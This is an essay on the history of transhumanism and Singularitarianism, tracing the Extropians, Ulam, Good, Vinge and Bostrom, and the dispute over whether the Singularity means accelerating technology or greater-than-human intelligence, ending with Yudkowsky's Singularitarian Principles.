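# Singularitarianism and transhumanism: the dispute over whether the Singularity is about technology or about intelligence, wisdom and morality

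## Transhumanism, the Singularity and the origin of the word "Singularitarian"

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Singularitarianism developed within transhumanism. Around 2000, a small group of transhumanists began to call themselves Singularitarians and to work for the Singularity, a predicted break in human history that they understood as the arrival of minds better than human ones. Other people used the word for runaway technological progress, or for the date past which nobody can forecast anything, and people often meant more than one of these at once.

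### The movement in the 1990s

In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom traces the word "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley. In 1957 Huxley wanted a name for the belief that the human species could transcend itself as a whole, rather than through an exceptional individual here and there. Not much of a movement followed for thirty years. In the 1970s and 1980s there were groups for life extension, cryonics, space colonies and futurism in general, but they often had no contact or common worldview.

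Max More did most to supply one. He had moved to California from Britain and changed his surname from O'Connor to remind himself to keep improving. In 1988 he and a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow brought out the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*. *The Extropian Creed*, an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, puts the print run at 50 copies. An e-mail list followed in 1991, the Extropy Institute in 1992 and a first conference in 1994. More also wrote what Bostrom regards as the first modern definition of transhumanism, which More (2001) dated to 1990 in a glossary for the movement. It covers any philosophy that aims to carry the evolution of intelligent life further and faster, past the present human form, through science and technology and "guided by life-promoting values".

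Extropianism was More's own branch of transhumanism. The name comes from "extropy", a term coined as the opposite of entropy, which More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined as the extent of a system's "intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement". Unlike entropy, which physicists can calculate, extropy is a metaphor. Extropians subscribed to a set of principles, seven of them by 1998: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. An earlier set of five had included "spontaneous order", a phrase with clear libertarian associations, and Bostrom takes its replacement by "open society" as a sign that More was moving away from that politics. He had not moved very far, since in the 1998 text he still preferred "exchange over compulsion" and rejected central control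 by experts.

The Extropians described technology as only a means before the Singularitarians did. In the *Principles*, More wrote that Extropians see technology "not as an end in itself" but as a means of improving life. He also put wisdom alongside intelligence in the first principle and moral self-improvement in the second, and he listed benevolence among the foundations of good relationships.

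Still, much of the Extropians' discussion was about the technologies. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* (Hibbert, Eder and colleagues) admits that they tended to favour ones that outsiders found weird, or that solved problems most people did not think of as problems. Extropians regarded ageing, for example, as a technical fault that medicine might one day repair. Anyone who would die too soon to benefit could turn to cryonics, which Robert Ettinger had proposed in 1962. A cryonics organisation stores the body in liquid nitrogen until future medicine can undo both the freezing damage and whatever killed the patient.

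That future medicine was supposed to come from nanotechnology in the strong sense Eric Drexler used in *Engines of Creation* (1986), meaning machines that build things atom by atom and are small enough to enter a cell and repair it. The same tools would make uploading possible. This involves scanning a brain finely enough to record its network of neurons, combining that record with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and running the result on a computer. If it works, the person's memory and personality continue as software. The FAQ also describes a more gradual version, in which tiny computers replace the neurons one at a time and consciousness never stops. Transhumanists also hoped for more modest enhancements, such as drugs for memory and concentration, genetic engineering and closer links between people and computers.

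These hopes depended on one another, and many depended on Drexler's ideas. But as Bostrom points out, transhumanism itself did not depend on any of them, including the Singularity. Some transhumanists thought the Singularity was likely, while others thought that progress in AI would probably never produce a very sudden change. Bostrom, who took part in the movement as well as writing its history, founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher David Pearce in 1998, partly to shed the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier gatherings. The Observer (1995), for example, reported that Extropians had their own T-shirts, handshake and greeting, "Upward and Outward!"

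### Where the word "Singularity" came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function is no longer well-behaved, as when 1/(T − x) grows without bound as x approaches T. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in 1958, in a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. He recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer go on living as they had before.

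This single secondhand sentence is weak evidence of what von Neumann believed, but its content is clear enough. In it, technology accelerates and human life cannot continue in its familiar form, but there is nothing about minds greater than ours.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than we could, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He did not use the word "singularity" in the passage that later writers quote. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom's history omits this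 condition when quoting him. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000.

The first steps of Good's argument are hard to fault, since they almost follow from the definition. It is less clear that an explosion follows, because Good gave no reason why each round of design should bring a large improvement rather than a small one, or take a month rather than a decade.

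Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's idea with von Neumann's word "singularity". In a 1983 article in *Omni* magazine, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point beyond which we can see no better than into a black hole. He was partly interested as a novelist, and complained that a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people who were in stasis during the event find that the rest of humanity has disappeared.

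Vinge (1993) made the full case in *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Like von Neumann, he started from the acceleration of technology, but he named its cause as the imminent creation, by technology, of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. Once such entities drove progress, he argued, it would go much faster and might well include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter timescale. He supported this with an analogy from evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because every trial has to happen in the world. Humans can simulate the trial in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought a mind that ran such simulations much faster than ours would leave us about as far behind as we have left the animals.

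Old models therefore stop working at the Singularity, because we cannot model the beings who shape events from then on. In Ulam's report, technology alone brings human affairs to their limit, whereas in Vinge's account technology produces a mind, which then causes both the rapid progress and our inability to predict what comes next.

Vinge saw the difference. He quoted Ulam's sentence and remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress" rather than superhuman intellect. In a parenthesis in 1993, he wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and that without it we would merely have more technical riches than we could absorb. He also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. If hardware fell far short of the brain, or if machines could not think at all, computing power would level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the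 design work needed for further improvement. People would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". Vinge thought this would probably look like a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress. By his definition, a society could have marvellous technology without a Singularity, a distinction that anticipated the later dispute over the word.

He did not assume that the new mind would be a machine on its own. He listed four ways in which it might come about:

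- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that wake up together with their users;
- links between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect itself.

Only the awake computer is a stand-alone AI. Vinge called networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought this was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because it builds on a mind that already works. His examples were everyday ones, such as human-computer teams at chess tournaments and office networks that make a group more effective than its members.

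Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also prove safer, but he was disappointed. He feared that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because evolution has taught humans to regard competition in a deadly light. He suggested that a creature built from scratch might be kinder than one "based on fang and talon". Vinge made this remark in passing and offered no argument for it, but he was already asking about the new mind's character as well as its power.

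He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware, a trend in technology. People who defined the Singularity by minds and people who defined it by technology were often looking at the same trend, which helps explain why the two ideas were so easy to confuse.

### The Extropians list and Mark Plus

The confusion appeared on the Extropians mailing list, an open e-mail forum where, by Bostrom's account, many people first met transhumanist ideas in the mid-1990s. He concedes that the quality of the postings varied, but says the best were ahead of anything in print. Members often discussed the Singularity, and for two weeks in September 1998 they argued over Vinge's version of it. The economist Robin Hanson kept a selection of the posts, *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998).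 It opens with Hal Finney, one of the list's regulars, asking whether posthumans would be understandable at all. If posthumans are to us as we are to insects, Finney observed, then trying to analyse their behaviour looks as hopeless as an insect trying to understand human society.

Nobody on the list had the authority to settle what the word meant. Transhuman Page's *The Singularity*, a guide that the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg maintained, states, "There is no clear definition." He wrote that the word usually meant a time of change too fast for us to imagine, when humanity becomes posthumanity, and noted that some people thought the whole idea was "technocalyptic dreaming".

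In the FAQ, Dani Eder and Peter McCluskey gave a definition of the Singularity that depends on a growing number of brains rather than on superhuman minds. A new technology such as agriculture lets the population grow, and a larger population has more brains at work, so the next technology arrives sooner. Physical limits must eventually slow this process, so there will be a moment when technological progress is faster than it has ever been or ever will be again. They called that moment the Singularity. They then described Vinge's horizon as a different definition and noted the difficulty that a horizon recedes as one approaches it.

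Their estimate of the date brought minds back into the question by comparing computer hardware with the brain. They took the brain to have 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing at up to 1,000 times a second, for a total of 10¹⁷ bits per second. A good desktop chip of 1998 managed about 1.9 × 10¹⁰, and for the cost of hiring one engineer a company could buy a hundred such machines, for a total of roughly 2 × 10¹². Closing the remaining gap, a factor of 50,000, would take sixteen doublings, or about 32 years at one doubling every two years. The calculation covers only raw switching speed, not whether anyone would know how to program a mind. In the answer itself, the most common guess for the near edge of the Singularity was about 2035.

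The word "Singularitarian" came from the Extropians. They liked inventing words, and Mark Plus, whom The Observer listed among their notable members, was good at it. The *Lexicon of Terms*, a web copy of the Extropy Institute's vocabulary, includes several words he coined in August 1991, such as one for putting off one's cryonics arrangements and one for recovering from belief in a God. It also dates "Singularitarian" to 1991 and gives his definition as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". The lexicon's dates are not always reliable, since it assigns the title of Vinge's 1993 essay to 1986, but 1991 is plausible because Plus coined several other words that year.

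Plus used "Singularitarian" to mean someone who held an opinion about the future, and who did not have to act on it. The opinion may not have been about minds. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), a young writer on AI, quotes the definition then current, which he had not written, as advocacy of the idea that "technological progress will cause a singularity in human history". He kept the word but changed it to mean someone who acts to bring the Singularity about.

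He had wanted some distance from the Extropian label for years. In November 1996 he told the list that they should avoid the word "Extropian" where they could, because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". A member signing as Twirlip of Greymist (1996) quoted this in reply and suggested that "Singularity" might be only a poetic term, about as accurate as "sunrise". The new sense of "Singularitarian" caught on anyway. When More posted his glossary in December 2001, he apologised for not yet having made the obvious additions and gave "singularitarian" as one of two examples.

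The Singularitarians' goal was less settled than their name, because people disagreed about whether the Singularity is about technology or about intelligence, wisdom and morality. Yudkowsky and his allies said it is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, with technology as the means. The inventor Ray Kurzweil described it as the outcome of accelerating technology, and his version is the best known. Other writers expect the decisive change to be in human beings themselves, who will need wisdom to come through it well. Many critics think the Singularity is a belief system and that the useful question is why people hold it. The choice among these views depends heavily on whether more intelligent minds would change the pace of technology and whether they would also be better minds.

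## The view that the Singularity is greater-than-human intelligence

For Yudkowsky and his allies, the Singularity happens when someone creates a mind that thinks better than any human. Their main organisation was the Singularity Institute, which began in 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its page *What is the Singularity?* (2010), which a blogger copied that year, defines the Singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* lists the page among Yudkowsky's writings. The Institute had held this view for years. An earlier text, quoted in the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), describes humanity passing an upper limit on intelligence that had held since our species appeared, and calls the Institute a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity".

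Any route to such a mind would count, and only one had to work. The Institute's list of routes was much like Vinge's, with uploading added and computer networks left out. Yudkowsky told the Extropians list in September 1998 that he expected AI to come first, because each round of human enhancement takes two steps (the enhanced people must build the next enhancing technology) and the surgical methods he had in mind would have to begin in infancy. But he conceded that if enhanced humans got there first, his detailed account of AI would be irrelevant, though the result would still be the Singularity.

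The definition requires only a single mind well beyond the human range, which need not be fast or able to improve itself. The Institute thought speed would be impressive but "comparatively unimportant" next to better thinking. The fastest human nerve signals travel at 150 metres per second, two million times slower than light, and most neurons fire at most 200 times a second, while a computer chip of the time ran at two billion cycles a second. The Institute concluded that thinking a million times faster than we do should be physically possible, so that a subjective year would pass in 31 seconds.

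The Institute's example of better thinking was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times larger, with prefrontal areas six times larger, which is a modest change in brain structure for such a large change in ability. The genetic difference is also small. The Institute took the two species' DNA to be 98.4 per cent the same, which leaves a difference of 48 million base pairs in a genome of 3 billion, or 12 million bytes at two bits per pair. Even a small difference can be hard to find, however, and evolution took about five million years to produce this one.

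On this view, other technologies matter to the Singularity only if they help to create a smarter-than-human mind. A cure for ageing would be welcome, but it would not make people smarter. In a series for the magazine *GOOD*, Michael Anissimov and Roko Mijic argued that smarter-than-human intelligence deserves more attention than spaceflight or cleaner energy, because intelligence is what enabled humans to change the world.

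The Institute's introductory page uses the word "technological" in its definition of the Singularity, and nowhere does it claim that the Singularity is not about technology. The closest it comes is a remark that a future with smarter minds goes beyond the usual visions of "bigger and better gadgets".

People close to the Institute also used the word less strictly. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write that later writers used "the Singularity" as a name for Good's intelligence explosion, which requires minds that keep improving minds. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) quotes the organisers of the 2009 Singularity Summit, who called the Singularity an "event horizon" in predicting technology that would follow strong AI or enhanced human intelligence. In their version, the Singularity is the failure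 of prediction that smarter minds cause.

### The letter to Dr. Dobb's Journal

Yudkowsky thought that people had come to use the word "Singularity" for the wrong thing, and he explained how this had happened. In December 1999, Michael Swaine wrote in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programmers' magazine, that the Singularity was the rapid pace of change, which shows in steep graphs of processing power and makes forecasting fail. Yudkowsky replied in a letter published in March 2000, which he reposted in July 2001 to answer the question "What is the singularity?"

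According to the letter, the word "singularity" began in mathematics, with functions that go to infinity. Physicists then used it for the centre of a black hole, where gravity becomes infinite and the known laws of physics break down. Vinge borrowed the black hole as an image of a future with minds greater than ours, and people later brought the infinities back.

Some people tried to calculate the date of the Singularity. The best-known attempt compared chips with brains, as the Extropians' FAQ did, and arrived at 2035, which Yudkowsky already considered obsolete. Others projected when engineers would work at the scale of single atoms, or when life expectancy would rise by more than a year every year. Yudkowsky and others instead asked what would happen after smarter minds arrived. If computing speeds double every two years while humans do the research, then computers that do the research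 themselves might need two years for the first doubling, one year for the next, then six months, then three. He and others had speculated "half-seriously" that this curve goes to infinity.

The two habits then merged, and people began to use "Singularity" for any graph about the future that went to infinity for any reason. Yudkowsky's example was world population, whose past growth fits a hyperbola better than an exponential. The hyperbola reaches infinity in 2029. This projection has nothing to do with smarter minds, but people easily mistook it for Vinge's idea because it contains a mathematical singularity. Yudkowsky concluded that the word "really means" the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of our predictions.

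This is convincing as a history of Vinge's idea. Vinge wrote in 1998 that he never meant anything would become infinite, and that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the word "Singularity". In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he started from decades of exponential improvement in computers, asked what the "killer app" would be, and answered that it would be creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans.

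The view is weaker as a claim about who gets to define the word. Yudkowsky credited Vinge with the first use of "singularity" about the future, but Ulam had used it in 1958 for something much closer to Swaine's meaning. In 1998 Vinge agreed with Sandberg that people could reasonably use the word for several things connected with technical progress, and said only that his own use was narrower.

When Hanson tried to confine the 1998 discussion to Vinge's concept, Yudkowsky answered that the Singularity was a real event that happens to civilisations, and that Vinge had noticed it rather than invented it. This doesn't settle the matter either, because accelerating technology might be a real event too, and evidence that both will happen wouldn't show which one deserves the name. To reserve the name for greater-than-human intelligence, the Singularitarians needed a reason to think that a smarter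 mind differs in kind from everything else on the graphs.

### The argument from the source of technology

The Institute's reason was that intelligence is where technology comes from. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Technology is a product of intelligence.
2. All technology so far has left the human mind as it was.
3. So a technology that creates a better mind would change the source of progress, which no earlier technology has done.

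To support the second premise, the Institute wrote that the human brain had not changed since the fifteenth century. People then could not have predicted the twentieth century, even though the people who created it had no better minds. According to the Institute, the last real improvement in intelligence came about a hundred thousand years ago, and everything we call progress has happened since.

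The first premise is true in that there would be no technology without intelligence. But institutions, accumulated knowledge and tools also produce technology. Damien Sullivan made this case on the Extropians list in a post called "Singularity: been there, done that". He argued that rich countries make things other countries cannot, although the individuals are much the same, because literacy, reliable contracts and market prices let people organise themselves in more complex ways. He had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. He thought a large company was already a kind of superintelligence, even though nobody in it had a superhuman mind.

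The two premises are also in tension. In a post to the same list, *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) pointed out that progress sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while the speed of the brain stayed the same. He was arguing against the idea that progress depends on processing speed, but his point also applies to the quality of thought if the second premise is right. The more firmly we hold that the human mind has not changed, the more of the acceleration we must attribute to other causes, such as larger populations, writing or trade.

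A Singularitarian can answer that all these things depend on human intelligence. Chimpanzees have had as much time as we have, and they have no libraries or companies. The Institute asked whether a gathering of apes could have foreseen human intelligence, or understood it if someone had explained it to them. If they could not, organising minds of one kind does not always make up for lacking a better kind. I think this answer saves a modest form of the first premise, that intelligence limits what a species can do with its institutions and tools. It doesn't show that a small gain in intelligence would bring a large gain in technology.

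Whether the second premise is true depends on what we count as part of a mind. The premise is at least roughly right if a mind is only what goes on inside an unaided skull. But if a mind also includes the notebook, the schooling and the computer, then technology has been improving minds for thousands of years. Vinge considered close teamwork between people and computers a possible route to the Singularity, so he could not easily dismiss this broader definition. He told the Extropians list about a man in the audience at a 1982 AI conference who thought one version of this route, in which people and their machines form a single larger organism, had "happened centuries ago".

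The conclusion follows if we accept both premises, but it concerns the kind of change that would occur, not its size. For the size, the Institute relied on one precedent, the appearance of modern humans. That change was large but slow. By the Institute's own dating, people had their present minds for nearly all of those hundred thousand years before they had an industrial economy. A new mind might not have to wait so long, because it would start with our libraries and laboratories. But the definition doesn't establish whether it would then make progress much faster.

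### Bostrom's three claims and two cases

Bostrom separated these questions in 1998. Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea and that thirteen did. Bostrom's comment, which More and Vita-More (2013), in *The Transhumanist Reader*, reprinted, complains that different authors mean different things by "the singularity", and that sometimes the same author does. He distinguished three:

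- **Verticality:** a time when technology develops extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** a time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

The second claim is narrower than the Singularitarians' definition, since it leaves out enhanced humans. Bostrom thought that Vinge believed all three claims, but could not tell which of them belonged to the definition. If the first two came true and the third did not, then either there was no singularity, or there was one and Vinge had been wrong about what it was like. Bostrom called this question purely verbal but worth settling, so that people would not talk past one another.

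Vinge replied that very fast change was only "a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. His own position was that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that once it existed, progress would be harder for us to understand than past advances had been.

Bostrom also considered what would happen if either mature nanotechnology or superintelligence arrived without the other. With only nanotechnology, he expected progress to be very fast by the standards of the time. He still did not think there would be a singularity, because designing complex machines and medical instruments would remain a huge job, and several years would pass before nanotechnology made most things. With only superintelligence, he said there "might still be a singularity". He thought nobody could turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, but the world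 might still become radically different in a very short time, especially if we count thought and experience among its important features.

The definitions sort the two cases differently:

| What "Singularity" means | Nanotechnology without superintelligence | Superintelligence without nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than-human intelligence | No, because humans still do all the designing | Yes, as soon as the new mind exists |
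| Very fast technological change | Not for Bostrom, though a lower standard of "very fast" would include it | Only if the new mind speeds up technology in other ways |
| Unpredictability | No, if forecasting is hard only in the usual way | Yes if the new mind's actions are beyond us, which Bostrom doubted |

Vinge agreed with Bostrom about the first case, which he thought would end in the golden age without further progress that he had described in 1993. Bostrom wrote only "might" about the second case, but Singularitarians, by their definition, would call the new mind a Singularity even if it spent its first decade only thinking in a laboratory.

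Bostrom thought that superintelligence and nanotechnology would each soon lead to the other. A superintelligence could work out how to build nanotechnology, and nanotechnology could supply enough computing power to develop AI or run uploaded human brains. If he was right, the two definitions might date the Singularity only a few years apart. People who disagree about the definition could then agree on most of the forecast, but they would still disagree about which research to support.

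Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition. It is a very strong claim, because it means nobody can know much about the world afterwards, so there would be no point in trying to make the Singularity go well. He thought the new minds' values would be one guide to what they did. Finney made a similar point with insects. A butterfly has no idea what a human being is, but it can predict us well enough for its needs by treating us as large animals and flying away. We might likewise predict some of what a posthuman would do without understanding its thoughts.

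Vinge conceded part of this, and Hanson accepted that by "unknowable" Vinge did not literally mean that we could know nothing. The letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal* still included the breakdown of prediction, but as a result of greater-than-human intelligence. I think the definition is better without the breakdown of prediction. We could in principle check whether a mind surpassed every human mind, but how much we can predict depends on who is predicting and how much detail they want.

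The narrow definition frustrated Hanson, who had hoped to test Vinge's dramatic views about how soon superhuman minds would come and how fast things would change afterwards. By the end of the discussion, he had decided that those views were not part of Vinge's concept, and that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans." That claim is much easier to accept than a forecast of upheaval within a few years of the first superhuman mind, but it is also much less informative.

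### The principle of Ultratechnology

The Singularitarians' definition did not specify how a mind could become greater than human. People have long claimed that meditation, prayer or the right philosophy can raise us to a higher level of thought. Yudkowsky excluded these methods in *The Singularitarian Principles* with Ultratechnology, one of four principles he treated as part of the definition of a Singularitarian. It describes the Singularity as a natural, non-mystical event that technology triggers. Greater-than-human intelligence therefore had to involve "a hardware improvement, not just a new personal philosophy".

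His test for technology was whether you do the thing by pressing a button or by chanting a spell. AI, changes to the brain's neurons and brain-computer links passed, but having a brilliant idea did not. "Hardware" is a slightly odd word for this, because a better AI might run on the same computer as a worse one. He seems to have meant a change in the system that does the thinking, rather than a new thought in the same brain.

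Yudkowsky's stated reason was to prevent misuse of the word. He expected the movement to attract "a lot of loonies" if it went public, and he thought the idea would fall apart if it also covered religious prophecies and rituals. Another reason, which he did not give here, follows from the Institute's argument about the source of technology. If a new way of thinking in an unchanged brain could count as greater-than-human intelligence, the scientific method might have been a Singularity, and the claim that all earlier progress left the mind as it was would no longer hold.

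The principle allowed religious people to be Singularitarians. Someone could believe that the Singularity would set off Armageddon, provided they kept that belief out of the engineering. Yudkowsky said that if he were convinced he had found a magical ritual for creating an AI, he would use it "in a flash", but judging from history, he didn't think such a ritual would work.

Yudkowsky was more relaxed about the definition of the Singularity itself. The *Principles* allow a Singularitarian to define it as a drastic global change from accelerating technological progress, a definition he objected to in *Dr. Dobb's Journal* two months later. A person could therefore disagree with him about what the Singularity was and still be a Singularitarian, but not if they expected to bring it about without technology. He acknowledged that the group had inherited a fascination with technology from the transhumanists,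 but wrote that someone could be "blasé about tech" and still be a full Singularitarian.

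## How the Singularitarian Principles set the movement apart from transhumanism

The Singularitarians had their own mailing list before they had defined themselves. In *LIST*, an announcement to the Extropians, Yudkowsky (1999) offered a restricted forum to people who wanted to bring the Singularity about as fast as possible. He called the Extropians list its parent, but repeated complaints that its members rarely discussed what to do now, that the people talking had no resources to do anything, and that too many posts were poor. He hoped to attract Internet tycoons, AI researchers and science-fiction authors. Since the movement had more brains than money, he was willing to admit "any random millionaire" with a slight interest. The charter excluded philosophy and ethics, techniques for personal improvement, and debate about whether a given future was desirable, all of which people could still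 discuss on the Extropians list.

In 1999 the difference between Singularitarians and transhumanists was mostly a division of labour. *The Singularitarian Principles*, which Yudkowsky dated 1 January 2000, made it a difference in what people committed themselves to.

### Four principles that define and five that describe

In an early draft of the Singularitarian Principles, Yudkowsky tried to define a Singularitarian exactly. Each principle had to work as an absolute test, even for an AI that was itself a Singularitarian, and this required so many qualifications that most of the principles stopped being interesting. He kept four as definitional. The other five are descriptive, so a person can reject any of them and still be a Singularitarian.

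| Principle | Kind | What it asks of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Definitional | Take the idea of a smarter mind seriously enough for it to change how you think |
| Activism | Definitional | Act to make the Singularity more likely |
| Ultratechnology | Definitional | Rely on technology, not on ritual or a new philosophy |
| Globalism | Definitional | Accept the same fate as everyone else |
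| Apotheosis | Descriptive | Hope for endless growth for every human being |
| Solidarity | Descriptive | Pursue the Singularity as humanity's best chance of survival |
| Intelligence | Descriptive | Put intelligence above any ideology, including this one |
| Independence | Descriptive | Make the Singularity your own goal, with or without a movement |
| Nonsuppression | Descriptive | Leave other people's technologies alone |

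The surviving text is version 1.0.2, which Yudkowsky revised in April 2001, so some of it may be later than the first release. In October 2000 he had told the Extropians list that the Principles needed revision. A remark about "the invention of Friendly AI" is probably an addition. Other passages are older. The section on Activism refers to the creation of the Singularity Institute, which happened in July 2000, as a future event, and Yudkowsky had already used some of the wording of Apotheosis in *Dreams of Transcendence* in 1999.

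The principle called Singularity requires little agreement about what the Singularity is. Yudkowsky thought that people's beliefs about it shouldn't much affect what they did, so someone who expected only enormous economic growth and an end to poverty should divide their efforts in about the same way as someone who expected the whole planet to become a computer. This is doubtful, because a person who expects only growth has reason to support anything that raises output, whether or not it leads to a smarter mind. Yudkowsky was more interested in how thinking about the Singularity affects character. He thought that people who try to imagine a mind more rational than any human start to notice which of their own habits are merely human, and can try to correct them.

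### Acting on the Singularity instead of expecting it

Yudkowsky later said that he had asked Mark Plus for ownership of the word "Singularitarian" and received it. He changed its meaning from belief to action and put rough numbers on the principle of Activism. By his estimate, helping when an opportunity comes along satisfies the principle by 25 per cent, looking for opportunities by 50, and planning and creating them by 80. He acknowledged that many Singularitarians might only be waiting for something to do, but he required them to have at least the will to act.

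Yudkowsky's allies used "Singularitarian" in the same way. Worley wrote in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* that a person can think the Singularity will occur without being a Singularitarian. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Guardians of the Gene Pool* compared the word to "environmentalist", which doesn't mean someone who believes the environment exists. In 2002, a critic wrote that the Singularity appealed to libertarians because it required no collective action. Yudkowsky responded by asking what he and his colleagues were doing at the Singularity Institute, "knitting sweaters?"

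The call to action only weakly distinguishes Singularitarianism from transhumanism in general, because Max More had also called for action in 1998. His principle of practical optimism ruled out "passively waiting and wishing for tomorrow", and he wanted Extropians to encourage support for crucial research. The difference is in what people were supposed to act on. More's Extropians worked mainly on themselves, with neurochemical enhancers, meditation, accelerated learning and applied psychology, and they tried to improve the world by setting an example and communicating ideas. Singularitarians work on an external event, the Singularity. Self-improvement might help them do that, but it isn't their goal, which is presumably why the 1999 charter directed discussion of it back to the Extropians list.

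Under the principle of Independence, nobody should need a movement in order to act. If every other Singularitarian died, the last one would carry on. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice gives Bob a million dollars for his plan, and Bob hires Carol, who has the skill to carry it out. Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because each is using the others to reach their own goal. Yudkowsky warned that this principle might reflect his personal philosophy more than the other principles did, and that nobody yet knew how well it would work in practice.

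In September 2000, while some members wanted a vote on whether to call themselves "Singularitarians" or "Singularians", John Grigg jokingly suggested "Eliezerarians". Eliezer Yudkowsky told him to wash out his mouth with soap and said "This is not a cult". In line with the principle of independence, he denied having authority over any other Singularitarian. Worley likewise described the Principles as just Yudkowsky's ideas about how Singularitarians should be.

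### One goal instead of a list of enhancements

More listed fifteen technologies that would speed up human transformation, with AI tenth, between electronic communications and neuroscience. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel describes the Extropians as wanting to push ahead with "every kind of technology as fast as possible". Worley wrote that Singularitarians work only on the technologies that lead to the Singularity, because everything else would either stop mattering afterwards or develop much faster then.

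In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set a schedule for this goal. He thought AI was the best candidate for creating the Singularity and nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. So he argued that the movement had to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out dumber than a human but can redesign itself, before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. His target was 2010, though he preferred 2005. He meant these dates as deadlines for the movement, not forecasts of what would happen without it.

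Under the principle of Solidarity, he argued for hurrying the Singularity. Any species that survives long enough, he said, will eventually create a mind greater than its own, because someone will experiment with brains or with AI whatever the safeguards. Someone will also eventually create a weapon that could destroy the species. We can only choose which comes first, and a superintelligence might at least have a conscience. Delay would leave the same choice to a later generation while people now alive died of old age. All four of his grandparents were living, and he wanted them to stay alive. Enforcing a delay would also take coercion, which would tend to drive the research into secrecy, probably in the hands of rogue states or terrorists.

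This argument's weak point is its assumption that delay changes nothing. A later generation might face the same choice with a better idea of how to build a safe AI. Worley thought that an AI produced at the time he was writing was very likely to be unfriendly, stupid or evil, and that a few more years of research would make this much less likely. He still opposed delay because he thought the same research brings the Singularity closer and makes it safer. His reasoning holds only if safety research keeps up with other AI research.

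The decision to put everything into one goal also depends heavily on when a smarter mind is expected to arrive. If it is ten years away, relatively little is lost by leaving ageing research to it, but if it is a century away, everyone who relied on it will be dead. Many transhumanists did not share the Singularitarians' forecast, as Finney reminded Yudkowsky in August 1999. Yudkowsky had just called a fairly large share of them naive technophiles who thought they could take "controlled sips from a tidal wave". A transhumanist who funded research on ageing might have wanted the same things as a Singularitarian and disagreed only about which technology would arrive in time to provide them.

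### A Singularity for everyone

Globalism separates the Singularitarian from the person Yudkowsky called a posthumanist. He compared the term "Singularitarian" to "libertarian". A libertarian advocates liberty for a whole society, for whatever reason. Objectivists, the followers of Ayn Rand, count as libertarians even though they regard altruism as evil, and so does someone who took up the cause on an astrologer's advice. But a man who wants liberty only for himself isn't a libertarian, since he could get what he wanted by becoming a dictator.

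A Singularitarian advocates the Singularity as something that happens to the whole human race. Yudkowsky gives the example of a posthumanist who believes that the first person to upload will take everything and leave the rest of humanity with nothing, and who intends to be that person. Her upload would count as the Singularity because it would create a greater-than-human mind, but she is not a Singularitarian because she wants it only for herself.

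The Principles' definition of a Singularitarian does not require altruism. A Singularitarian may be "in it for the godhood" if they think other people can become gods too. They may expect whoever builds the first AI to control the universe, provided they would let a fellow Singularitarian build it instead. They may even expect the Singularity to wipe out humanity, provided they don't expect to be spared.

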